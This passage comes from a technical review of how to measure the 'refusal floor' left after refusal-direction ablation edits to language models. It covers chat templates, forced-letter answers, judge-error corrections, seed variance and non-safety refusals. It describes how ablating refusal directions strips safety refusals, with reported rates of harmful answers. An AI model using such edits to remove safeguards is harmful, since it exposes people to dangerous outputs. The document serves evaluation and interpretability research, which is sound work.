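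Young gave every model the same system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." This makes the comparison fair, but the results may not match what users of a particular model see. The older Gemma's template has no place for a system prompt, so Young put the sentence in the user's turn.

### The tokens just before the answer

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers a possible reason why the template has so much influence. It locates the decision to refuse at the last token the model processes before it starts to reply. That token is part of the template and contains none of the user's words, so information about the request and the system prompt has to reach it through attention.

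Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations at that token effectively use. Suppose the activations vary by λ₁, λ₂ and so on along their principal axes, the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation. The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If ten axes have equal variance, the ratio is 10. If one axis has a variance of 91 and nine others have 1 each, the ratio is 10,000 / 8,290, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis.

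The ratio at the decision token was 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. At the same layers, positions within the prompt's content had ratios above 40, 33 and 35 in the first three models. So the variation between prompts at the decision token fits in roughly 8 to 15 dimensions, even though the residual stream has thousands of coordinates.

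A changed system prompt or a missing marker could plausibly alter what reaches such a narrow channel, and so change the refusal rate. But the finding can't explain why Llama-2 reacted to its system prompt and Qwen did not, because Llama-2 isn't among the four models tested and the channel is narrow in all four, including a Qwen model. The result also comes from a single-author preprint, and the value for Llama-3.1-8B varied between 10.2 and 14.2 depending on the texts and the scaling.

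An evaluator who sends a request without the chat template leaves out the token at which whether the model refuses is normally determined. Arditi and colleagues note that some chat models behave poorly without their templates anyway, so a floor measured this way applies to a use the model was not trained for.

### When the answer must be a letter

Multiple-choice safety tests can't measure a refusal floor. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They put each question to unedited Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both with its answer options and without them, as an open question.

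Over repeated samples, Llama refused the open questions 10.1% of the time and Qwen 1.3%. Both almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions that Llama had refused in at least six of ten open attempts. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused, so its refusals did not reflect a lack of knowledge.

The instruction to reply with a single letter, not the presence of answer options, caused the drop in refusals on multiple-choice questions. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama mostly refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly as multiple-choice, and varied the instructions around them. As a proxy for refusal, they used the probability that the answer begins with "I", a word that opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. This probability was about 0.5 when the prompt showed the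 options but gave no instruction about the form of the answer. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter cut it to about 0.05. The effect was the same for three different wordings, and whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's turn.

The activations are consistent with this. In Llama, activations for open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction (0 means perpendicular and 1 means aligned). The multiple-choice versions scored about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. Removing the direction barely changed the probabilities of the answer letters. In Qwen3-8B, the pattern was much weaker and was based on few refused questions.

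A refusal floor measured on multiple-choice questions is close to meaningless because the baseline is already near zero. A near-zero rate after the edit is therefore no evidence that the edit removed anything, and conditional retention would be calculated from only a handful of refusals. WMDP is a poor choice even when its questions are open-ended, because a model that refuses 1% or 10% of the prompts before the edit has few refusals for the edit to remove.

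### Reasoning on or off

Many recent models can write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the template controls whether they do. In Qwen3-8B, for example, switching reasoning off places an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's turn, so the last tokens before the answer differ between the two modes.

Young switched reasoning off for every model, including two whose templates open a reasoning block by default. The resulting floors may be too high or too low for people who leave it on, because reasoning can lead a model either to refuse or to comply. Reblitz-Richardson reports both effects in GPT-OSS. Reasoning also counts toward the length limit. At 512 tokens, the cap that Young and Arditi's group both used, a response could end before the answer begins, leaving the judge only the reasoning to label.

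### Reporting the floor by template and benchmark

Besides the edit, the judge and the decoding settings, a report of a refusal floor should state:

- the name, version and subset of each benchmark, with the number of prompts
- how many test prompts match those used to make the edit, how the matches were found, and the rate without them
- the exact system prompt, or that there was none, and where it went if the template has no place for it
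- whether reasoning was on, and whether the evaluator placed any text at the start of the model's answer
- the form of answer that the prompt asked for, and the length limit

A small grid can then replace the single pooled figure. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, each cell gives the percentage of prompts refused before and after the edit.

| Template | JailbreakBench (100) | HarmBench (159) | StrongREJECT (313) | XSTest, harmful (200) | SORRY-Bench (440) |
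|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt, reasoning off | 96 → 30 | 92 → 26 | 97 → 22 | 88 → 35 | 70 → 28 |
| No system prompt, reasoning off | 94 → 8 | 90 → 7 | 95 → 5 | 86 → 15 | 64 → 10 |
| Default system prompt, reasoning on | 97 → 34 | 93 → 30 | 97 → 27 | 90 → 38 | 72 → 31 |

With reasoning off, this model's floor, pooled over the five benchmarks, is about 28% with its default system prompt and 9% without one. An audit that used only StrongREJECT and no system prompt would report 5%, and one that used only XSTest with reasoning on would report 38%.

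The same judge and refusal rule should apply in every column, since *SORRY-Bench*'s own rule counts any unhelpful answer as a refusal. Every row should use the same prompts so readers can compare templates prompt by prompt. With 1,212 prompts, three templates and one response per prompt before and after the edit, the whole grid takes 7,272 responses, compared with the 97,828 generated and judged in Young's study.

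## Sampling error, judge error and variation between edits

A model that refuses none of 100 harmful prompts may still refuse some of the next 100. The textbook interval for a rate, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), can't express this, because it shrinks to zero width when p̂ is zero. Young uses the Wilson interval, which behaves sensibly near 0% and 100%. For x refusals among n prompts, with p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

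[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With no refusals, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 100 prompts that is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%.

| Refusals | Prompts | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 0 | 972 | 0% | 0% to 0.4% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 6 | 972 | 0.6% | 0.3% to 1.3% |

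A model with a true floor of 1% has a 37% chance of refusing none of 100 prompts (0.99 to the power of 100). Zero refusals on a set the size of JailbreakBench therefore doesn't establish a floor of zero. On 972 prompts, the same model would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing none.

These intervals assume that the prompts are independent draws from a larger population of requests. But benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts, which a model tends to refuse or answer together, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

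### How judge error creates an apparent floor

A larger prompt set doesn't help if the judge mislabels responses. Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as not refused. If F is the true floor,

observed rate = F × sensitivity + (1 − F) × (1 − specificity)

With a specificity of 0.97, a model that never refuses has an observed rate of 3%, however many prompts the evaluator uses. Solving the equation for F gives a correction:

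F = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.97, an observed refusal rate of 5% implies a true floor of 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. More than half of the apparent refusals are then the judge's mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

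*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the error rates above, the judge would overstate refusal rates below 37.5% and understate those above it. A true baseline of 90% would read as 85.8% and a true floor of zero as 3%, so the edit would look less effective than it was.

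The correction's accuracy depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which usually come from a small human-labelled sample. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a specificity of 0.968 (91 correct labels out of 94) for GPT-5.4 on a task of matching similar items in peer reviews. The Wilson interval for the corresponding error rate is 1.1% to 9.0%, so a refusal judge with the same test result could by itself create an apparent floor anywhere in that range.

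Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the interval for the corrected rate. If people labelled m₁ true refusals and m₀ other responses, and O is the observed rate, the variance of the estimate of F is approximately

[O(1 − O)/n + (1 − F)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + F² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

For the 5% example, with 972 test prompts and 100 human labels of each kind, this gives 2.2% plus or minus 3.9 points. The interval therefore runs from zero to about 6%, and the data are consistent with a model that never refuses. (Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly, which lowers the upper limit to about 5.5%.)

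About 85% of the variance in this example comes from the specificity term, and almost none from the sensitivity term. When the floor is low, human labels are therefore most useful on responses that are not refusals. Labeling 400 of these responses instead of 100 reduces the margin from 3.9 to 2.3 points.

### Why error rates may not carry over

A correction for judge error measured on an unedited model applies to edited versions only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on all of them. That is doubtful, because in Young's study keyword matching agreed with WildGuard much less after the models were edited.

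Suppose the judge has a specificity of 0.99 on the original model's responses and 0.95 on the edited model's, with a sensitivity of 0.95 on both. If the edited model never refuses, its observed refusal rate is 5%. Correcting that rate with the original model's specificity of 0.99 gives 0.04/0.94, or 4.3%, so nearly all of the false floor remains.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem for judges that mark answers right or wrong. Fiedler summarises a judge by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch between models.

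On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. When J differs this much, correcting both models with a single set of error rates can reverse the result. In Fiedler's case study, one comparison corrected this way ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them. That removes much of the reduction in human labelling, but it is hard to see another way to justify the correction.

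Judges can also be less consistent on one model's responses than on another's. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku label five copies of the same response. The five labels disagreed on 1 of 643 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B, both unedited models.

A very low observed refusal rate limits how often the judge can wrongly label responses as refusals. These false refusals contribute (1 − F) × (1 − specificity) to the observed rate, so if a judge labels 0.6% of a model's responses as refusals and the true floor is close to zero, its specificity on those responses must be about 99.4% or higher. Using a specificity of 0.97 in the correction would give a negative floor, a sign that this value doesn't apply to the model.

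### Variation between edits

An interval for one edited model's refusal rate leaves out the variation between edits. In Young's study, a partly random search chose each edit, so running it again with a different seed produced a different model. Young repeated ten edits of two small Qwen models with new seeds. The refusal rate changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. The two models in each pair didn't always refuse the same prompts either, with kappa ranging from 0.08 to 0.79.

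If each run has a standard deviation of σ, the squared difference d² between two runs averages 2σ². For k repeated edits, σ can therefore be estimated as

σ = √[(d₁² + … + d_k²) / 2k]

Two edits whose runs differed by 6 and 10 points would give a standard deviation of √((6² + 10²)/4), or 5.8 points. For Young's ten edits, it was 9.15 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.1.

The difference between an older model and a newer one includes the noise of two edits, so its standard deviation is 9.15 × √2, or 12.9 points. Young set the threshold for exceeding the noise at twice this, 25.9 points. Only 5 of the 16 older-versus-newer differences among the larger models exceeded this threshold.

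One repeated comparison shows how misleading a single run can be. After one type of edit, the newer small Qwen model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older one's with the first seed, with an interval from 11.6 to 16.9. With the second seed, the difference was 0.0. The interval was narrow because it accounted only for the choice of prompts, not for variation between seeds.

A constant standard deviation of 9.2 points makes little sense for a floor near zero. If an edit's runs averaged 5%, it would put the usual range at −13% to 23%. Young therefore also tried a model in which the variation depends on the refusal rate p:

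σ(p) = 0.83 × p(1 − p)

This gives 20.7 points at a refusal rate of 50%, 3.9 at 5% and 0.5 at 0.6%. Under this model, only 1 of the 16 differences exceeded twice the noise. It was an OLMo comparison in which the older model refused 3.6% of prompts and the newer one refused 65.0%.

The choice of threshold changes the conclusion of a Gemma comparison. After the same type of edit, the older Gemma model had a refusal rate of 26.6% and the newer one 0.6%. The 26.0-point difference barely exceeds the constant threshold of 25.9 points but falls short of the 32.4 points required under the second model.

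The two models of the noise fit about equally well, and ten repeated edits were too few to decide between them. The second seems more plausible near zero, where rates have little room to vary. Both assume, without testing it, that language models with 22 to 32 billion parameters vary as much between runs as those with 4 and 7 billion. Three of the repeat runs also differed in batch size. Leaving them out lowers the constant estimate to 7.2 points, but the same five differences still exceed the noise.

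### Paired tests, baselines and retention

When two models answer the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt is more precise than comparing their overall refusal percentages. McNemar's test does this using only the prompts on which the models disagree. It compares b, the number of prompts that only the first model refused, with c, the number that only the second refused. If the models refuse equally often, b and c should differ only by chance.

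The table gives Young's counts for the two Mistral Small models under one type of edit, on 972 prompts.

| | Older model | Newer model | Newer minus older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused before the edit | 541 (55.7%) | 715 (73.6%) | +17.9 points |
| Refused after the edit | 319 (32.8%) | 277 (28.5%) | −4.3 points |
| Highest possible retention | 59.0% | 38.7% | −20.3 points |

After the edit, the older model alone refused 141 prompts and the newer one alone refused 99. The difference in refusal rate is (99 − 141)/972, or −4.3 points, with an interval from −7.4 to −1.2. Treating the two sets of responses as unrelated would give a wider interval, about −8.4 to −0.2. McNemar's test gives p = 0.048 after correction for the study's 23 tests. The difference is therefore barely significant when only prompt sampling error is considered, and it is far below the 25.9 points needed to exceed the constant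 estimate of run-to-run noise.

Baseline adjustment subtracts the difference that existed before the edit, giving −4.3 − 17.9 = −22.2 points. The newer model's refusal rate therefore fell 22.2 points more than the older one's. Each prompt contributes four responses, two from the original models and two from the edited ones. Young therefore calculates the interval by drawing 972 prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's four responses together, and repeating the calculation 4,000 times. The interval runs from −26.1 to −18.4 but, like the McNemar test, leaves out run-to-run variation.

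The table gives only the maximum possible conditional retention, such as 319/541 for the older model, because these totals don't show how many of the prompts refused after the edit were also refused before it.

Baseline adjustment and retention can give quite different pictures of the gap between two models. Averaged over three types of edit, the newer Mistral model's refusal rate was 1.2 points lower than the older one's, or 19.2 points lower after baseline adjustment. Its retention was only 6.6 points lower, and the interval for that difference, including run-to-run variation, is −24.3 to +11.1.

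The gap arises partly because refusal can't fall below zero. Suppose one model goes from 56% to 4% and another from 74% to 4%. Baseline adjustment gives a difference of −18 points, although the edit removed nearly all the refusals in both models. Retention would be at most 7.1% and 5.4%, which better reflects how similar the results are. For models with low floors, retention is probably the more useful measure.

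### Random directions as a control

Refusal may drop because an edit removes the refusal direction or because it disturbs the model in general. To distinguish these effects, researchers remove a random direction in the same way and measure refusal again. If refusal falls from 90% to 12% when they remove the refusal direction, but only from 90% to 88% when they remove a random direction, little of the drop can be due to general disturbance.

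Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, used random directions as a control in models that answer spoken requests. They measured a model's tendency to refuse as the margin between its first-token scores for openers such as "I'm" and "Sorry" and those for openers such as "Sure" and "Here". In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the fitted direction at one layer lowered this margin by 7.10, while random directions changed it by at most 0.02. Removing the fitted direction also turned 75% of the model's refusals into harmful answers, compared with none for a random direction.

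Random directions are a fairly weak control. In a space with 4,000 coordinates, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,000 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes very little. The fitted direction was chosen because activations differ strongly along it. Foo and Lee therefore also describe a stricter control, a direction fitted in the same way to two groups of harmless prompts. This direction has a similar structure but doesn't reflect any difference between harmful and harmless requests.

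A random control also can't show what the fitted direction represents. Foo and Lee's harmless prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones were phrased as natural commands, so the direction could partly reflect phrasing. When they fitted it again with naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, and random directions still had almost no effect.

The control should use the same outcome as the claim, which for a refusal floor is the refusal rate in full responses. In four of Foo and Lee's models, ablation shifted the first-token margin by similar amounts (−5.56 to −7.69), but the share of refusals that became harmful answers was 75%, 49%, 10% and 0%.

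### Repeated sampling

Greedy decoding can hide refusals that a user would see with ordinary sampling. If a model has a 30% chance of opening with a refusal and a 70% chance of opening with help, greedy decoding always opens with help. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 0 the decoding is greedy, and at 1 the model draws tokens from its unmodified probabilities.

Larsen tested four unedited models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had responses with different labels. Among responses generated at the same temperature, labels differed for an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

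Part of this instability comes from the three-way labels. When Larsen counted partial help as compliance, the average share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Instability also depended on the topic of the request. A prompt was considered unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. About 89% of copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

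Greedy decoding wasn't perfectly repeatable either, probably because of small rounding differences in the GPU's calculations. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. Most of these differences in wording didn't change the label. For Llama, a single greedy response matched the majority label of five in 98.7% of cases, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures slightly overstate the agreement, since the single response is one of the five.

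These percentages may not hold for edited models. In each of Larsen's models, labels were less stable on prompts that the model complied with more often. An edit that turns firm refusals into borderline ones could therefore make labels less stable, but Larsen didn't test this.

Repeated sampling can measure either the average refusal rate or the share of prompts refused at least once. Suppose an edited model has a 20% chance of refusing each of 30 prompts and never refuses the other 70. Its greedy floor may well be zero, while its average refusal rate under sampling is 6%. With ten responses per prompt, each of the 30 has an 89% chance of being refused at least once, so we would expect at least one refusal on about 27% of all prompts.

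The share of prompts with at least one refusal is very sensitive to judge error. If the judge has a specificity of 0.97 and its mistakes are independent, a model that never refuses would appear to refuse at least once on 26% of prompts with ten responses per prompt (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Its average refusal rate would appear to be only 3%, so the average is the safer figure to report.

Ten responses to each of 100 prompts are also less informative than one response to each of 1,000 prompts. If rᵢ is the chance that the model refuses prompt i, the variance of the average rate over n prompts with k responses each is

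Var(r)/n + mean of r(1 − r)/(nk)

Generating more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. In the example with 30 uncertain prompts, the standard deviation falls from 2.4 points with one response per prompt to 1.1 with ten. A thousand different prompts of the same mix, with one response each, would reduce it to 0.75. A Wilson interval that treats the ten responses to each prompt as if they came from separate prompts would therefore be too narrow.

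## Refusals given for reasons other than harm

Chat models also decline harmless requests. If a user asks for a summary of an attached letter but there is no attachment, the model has to say so. If a user asks who wrote a novel that doesn't exist, an honest model says it doesn't know of the novel. Removing a direction estimated from harmful prompts may not change these replies, so a test set that includes such requests can have a refusal floor unrelated to safety.

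### Kinds of non-compliance

CoCoNot, a test collection that Brahman and colleagues published in 2024, has five categories of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. The prompt counts below come from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, and the examples are invented.

| Category | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 1,092 | "Which of these two contracts is better?", with no contracts attached |
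| Indeterminate | 289 | "Is blue a better colour than green?" |
| Unsupported | 1,049 | "Write down what the speaker says in this recording", put to a text-only model |
| Humanizing | 1,500 | "What was your favourite meal as a child?" |
| Safety concerns | 2,596 | "Write an email that tricks people into giving me their bank passwords" |

About 60% of the 6,526 prompts fall outside the safety category. Many of these don't call for a flat refusal. For example, the best reply to an incomplete request is usually a clarifying question.

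von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, divide refusals into those where the model cannot do something and those where it should not. They argue that earlier classifications mostly neglected the first group. Their own has 16 categories, and they used it to label more than 8,600 examples from public fine-tuning data. One refusal can belong to several categories, because the two reasons can apply together. For example, asking a text-only model to break into a neighbour's email account is both harmful and beyond its abilities.

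### Removing a safety direction

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by a team at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, tests whether these kinds of refusal depend on the same direction. The team built eleven sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Five sets are the CoCoNot categories, four come from SORRY-Bench, one comes from XSTest, and one comes from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. For each set, the team estimated a refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

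The paper gives the typical cosine similarity between two of the resulting directions as 0.4 to 0.6. Averaging its published values by type gives a mean similarity of 0.71 between two safety directions, 0.64 between two non-safety directions, and 0.42 between one of each. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because re-estimating a direction from other prompts in the same category gave similarities of 0.96 to 0.99.

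The team then ablated a single safety direction in three models and used WildGuard to label the responses. The table shows the share of 47 prompts in each set that the models still refused.

| Prompt set | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot, humanizing | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| CoCoNot, incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| CoCoNot, indeterminate | 45% | 49% | 28% |
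| CoCoNot, unsupported | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| CoCoNot, safety | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| SORRY-Bench, crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| SORRY-Bench, hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| SORRY-Bench, inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| SORRY-Bench, unqualified advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuardMix, safety | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| XSTest, harmful | 4% | 30% | 6% |

After the edit, Gemma's refusals of safety prompts fell sharply, to 17 of 329 (5%), but it still refused 79 of the 188 non-safety prompts (42%). Pooling all eleven sets gives a floor of 19%, though four-fifths of those refusals are unrelated to harm.

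The paper puts the refusal rates for non-safety requests at roughly 30% to 50%, although two of the twelve are well below that. Safety and non-safety requests are also less clearly separated in Llama, which still refused 43% of CoCoNot's safety requests. An earlier version of the paper used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported residual refusal of 35% to 64% across the eleven sets, with no clear gap between safety and other requests.

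Only the Gemma column compares a model with its own baseline. The team chose the 47 prompts in each set because the unedited Gemma refused them, and then reused them for the other two models. Llama's 11% on incomplete requests could therefore mean that the edit removed most of its refusals or that the unedited Llama seldom refused those prompts.

A second test avoided this problem for Gemma and two Qwen models by using only prompts that each model had refused. It also used a different safety direction. Gemma retained 4% of its safety refusals and 75% of its other refusals. Qwen-7B-Chat retained 8% and 24%, and a smaller Qwen model retained 3% and 40%. All three models kept a larger share of their non-safety refusals, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model, the prompts and the direction.

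The samples are small as well. Gemma refused 21 of the 47 humanizing prompts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 31% to 59%, and zero refusals out of 47 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.6%. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models.

WildGuard was the only judge in these tests, and it is least reliable on the kinds of replies this section covers. Three members of the team labelled 450 responses to XSTest prompts by hand. WildGuard agreed with them on 96.3% of the 401 responses where all three gave the same label, but on only 89.5% of the full set when the majority label settled disagreements. The disputed responses include clarifying questions and statements of inability followed by partial help. When a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, WildGuard labelled a request for more details about the friend as a refusal. Some of the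 42% in Gemma may be similar clarifying questions.

### Adding a direction

The team also ran the experiment in reverse, adding each direction to Gemma's activations on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The unmodified model had refused half of each group. At the greatest strength, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 98% on harmful prompts and at least 88% on harmless ones. The team concludes that all eleven directions act like a single control that makes the model refuse more often, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

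That conclusion depends partly on pushing so hard that nearly every response is a refusal. At the next strength down, the safety directions made Gemma refuse 96% to 100% of the harmless prompts, while the non-safety directions made it refuse 47% to 71%. The results from the weakest push are hard to interpret because Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of the harmless prompts, less than the 50% that the test set should have started from.

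The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. With the humanizing direction added, all of Gemma's refusals of 25 harmful prompts cited its limits as a machine. With the incomplete-request direction, 76% of its refusals treated the request as unclear. When a user asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma replied that it didn't know what the user meant.

The other two models showed this pattern less clearly. With the humanizing direction added, safety was still the most common reason for refusing in Llama (48%) and Qwen (64%). With the incomplete-request direction, Qwen mostly stopped refusing.

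### Features shared between kinds of refusal

To see what the directions have in common, the team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each entry d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and z is its strength. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one prompt, so an activation with thousands of coordinates becomes a short list of active features. Researchers can then see which prompts activate each one. The dictionaries for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer.

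The team scored each feature by how often it was active on prompts Gemma refused, minus how often it was active on harmless prompts Gemma answered. A feature active on 80% of the first group and 10% of the second would score 0.70. The team ranked the features by score separately for each of the eleven sets and kept the top 1,000.

Any two of these lists share between 731 and 977 features, whereas two random lists of that length would share about 61. The team concludes that refusals share a core set of features and also involve others specific to one subject or style of refusal. For example, one specific feature responds to requests for drawings, and another to requests to ridicule a person. Adding a few of the top-ranked features to Gemma's activations made it refuse more, while adding random features had a much weaker effect.

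The size of the core is uncertain. The paper reports that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appear in all eleven lists. This can't be right if some pairs of lists share fewer than 800 features. The earlier version gave 421 to 591, which would be possible. Ten of the eleven sets also used harmless prompts from the same collection, so some of the overlap could come from what those prompts have in common.

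The meaning of a shared feature is also unclear. The team had GPT-4 name features from the prompts that activated them most strongly. GPT-4 labeled one feature as being about missing input when the prompts came from all the benchmarks, but about malware and doxxing when they came from SORRY-Bench's crime prompts. The feature may contribute to both kinds of refusal, or the labels may just describe the prompts GPT-4 saw.

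### Separate mechanisms or one control

These results could mean either that models have separate mechanisms for declining harmful requests and impossible ones, or that both kinds of refusal go through the same mechanism and differ only in wording.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, give the most direct support for a shared control over both kinds of refusal. They wrote 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. In each group, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist, one asks for something unsafe, and two are answerable versions of these. For example, all four might ask for a phone number and differ only in the target. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79.

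Son and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate the unsafe prompts from their answerable versions, using only the models' activations. It correctly sorted 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts too, where guessing would get 50%. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts correctly sorted only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts. They propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason in its last layers.

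Son and colleagues probably overestimate the overlap. They report the similarity at the layer where it peaks, and they kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended. The knowledge prompts also cover topics such as fraud and personal data, so a model may treat some of them as harmful. The projection of each direction onto the average of the two, which they report as 0.92 to 0.95, adds no information beyond the cosine. For two directions of length one with cosine c, the projection is √((1 + c)/2), so it is 0.71 even when they are perpendicular.

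Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compare three causes of refusal in Qwen3-4B: ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflict with human values. For each cause, they built 64 pairs of prompts by changing one slot in a sentence. For example, they replaced the title in "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with that of an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. Adding or subtracting the direction for one cause also changed how often the model declined for the other two, which suggests that the directions share a component.

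They criticise the usual practice of taking the two groups of prompts from different datasets, because the direction can then pick up differences in phrasing. Nine of the Qatar team's eleven directions have this weakness, because CoCoNot and SORRY-Bench have no matching harmless prompts and the team took those from WildGuardMix. This may be why the two safety directions whose prompts come from a single source have cosines of only −0.06 to 0.31 with the four non-safety directions, while the other five safety directions have cosines of 0.33 to 0.72. A shared difference between datasets could have made the kinds of refusal look more alike than they are.

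Neither Son and colleagues nor Itai and colleagues ablated a safety direction and counted the knowledge refusals that remained. Their interventions on behaviour mostly show that a direction can push a model towards refusing. If two directions can each cause refusals, removing one leaves the other in place. Ablation is the more relevant test for a refusal floor because it shows which refusals depend on the removed direction.

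In the Qatar team's first test, removing a safety direction from Gemma eliminated 58% of its non-safety refusals, and in the second it eliminated 25%. These results don't fit well with a single mechanism controlling all refusals, because the non-safety refusals should then have collapsed along with the safety refusals. Fully separate mechanisms don't fit well either, because they would have left nearly all the non-safety refusals in place, unless the ablation did some general damage.

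The idea that each kind of refusal has its own direction runs into trouble too. When the team ablated any one of Gemma's four non-safety directions, at most 5% of the non-safety refusals disappeared. In the smaller Qwen model, however, removing the direction for indeterminate requests eliminated 51% of non-safety refusals and only 15% of safety ones. Partial overlap seems the best description, with the amount varying between models. (Refusals of harmful requests may themselves depend on several directions.)

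### What belongs in the floor

A refusal floor covers harmful prompts, so it should exclude replies to harmless requests that the model can't fulfill. If a model replies that it can't hear a recording because it can't process audio, counting that reply as a refusal makes the edited model look safer than it is.

The main argument for measuring these replies anyway is that losing them does a different kind of damage. A model that no longer declines the question about *Starlight Reverie* has to invent an author. A low refusal rate on harmful requests shows that the edit removed safety behaviour, but a low rate on unanswerable questions suggests that the edited model makes things up more often, so a single average of the two rates is hard to interpret.

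Evaluators should sort refusals by the request, not by the model's stated reason. If someone asks an edited model for help with a theft and it replies that it has no body, that reply is still a refusal of a harmful request and counts towards the floor. Evaluators should record the stated reason as a second label, since the Qatar team's results suggest that it can change while the refusal stays. Requests that are both harmful and impossible should have their own row, because a refusal there could have either cause. Requests for unqualified medical or legal advice are borderline, so a report should state how it classified them.

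Most of the dispute over mechanisms then no longer affects the measurement. People who believe in one control and those who believe in several can both accept that Gemma refused 5% of the safety prompts and 42% of the others after the edit. They would still disagree about whether another edit that lowers one rate will also lower the other. Measuring both rates before and after each edit can test this.

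## Why refusals of harmful requests survive the edit

Gemma-2-9B-IT still refused a few harmful requests after the Qatar team's edit, and the newer OLMo model in Young's study still refused most of them after one edit. Researchers have proposed several explanations, more than one of which could apply to the same model. The model may use more than one direction for refusal, or the estimated direction may be a poor match for the one it uses. Part of the direction may come back after the edit, or later layers may make up for the loss. A reasoning model may arrive at the refusal again while it reasons. Some refusals may also come from pretraining rather than safety tuning.

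Whether a refusal survives depends partly on chance in the edit, as well as on the model and the prompt. Young's repeated edits of the small Qwen models showed that a refusal can survive one run of an edit but not the next.

### More than one refusal direction

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, by a team at the Technical University of Munich and Google Research, replaces the single direction with a cone. A cone contains every direction that you can reach by adding up a few basis vectors with weights of zero or more:

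r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

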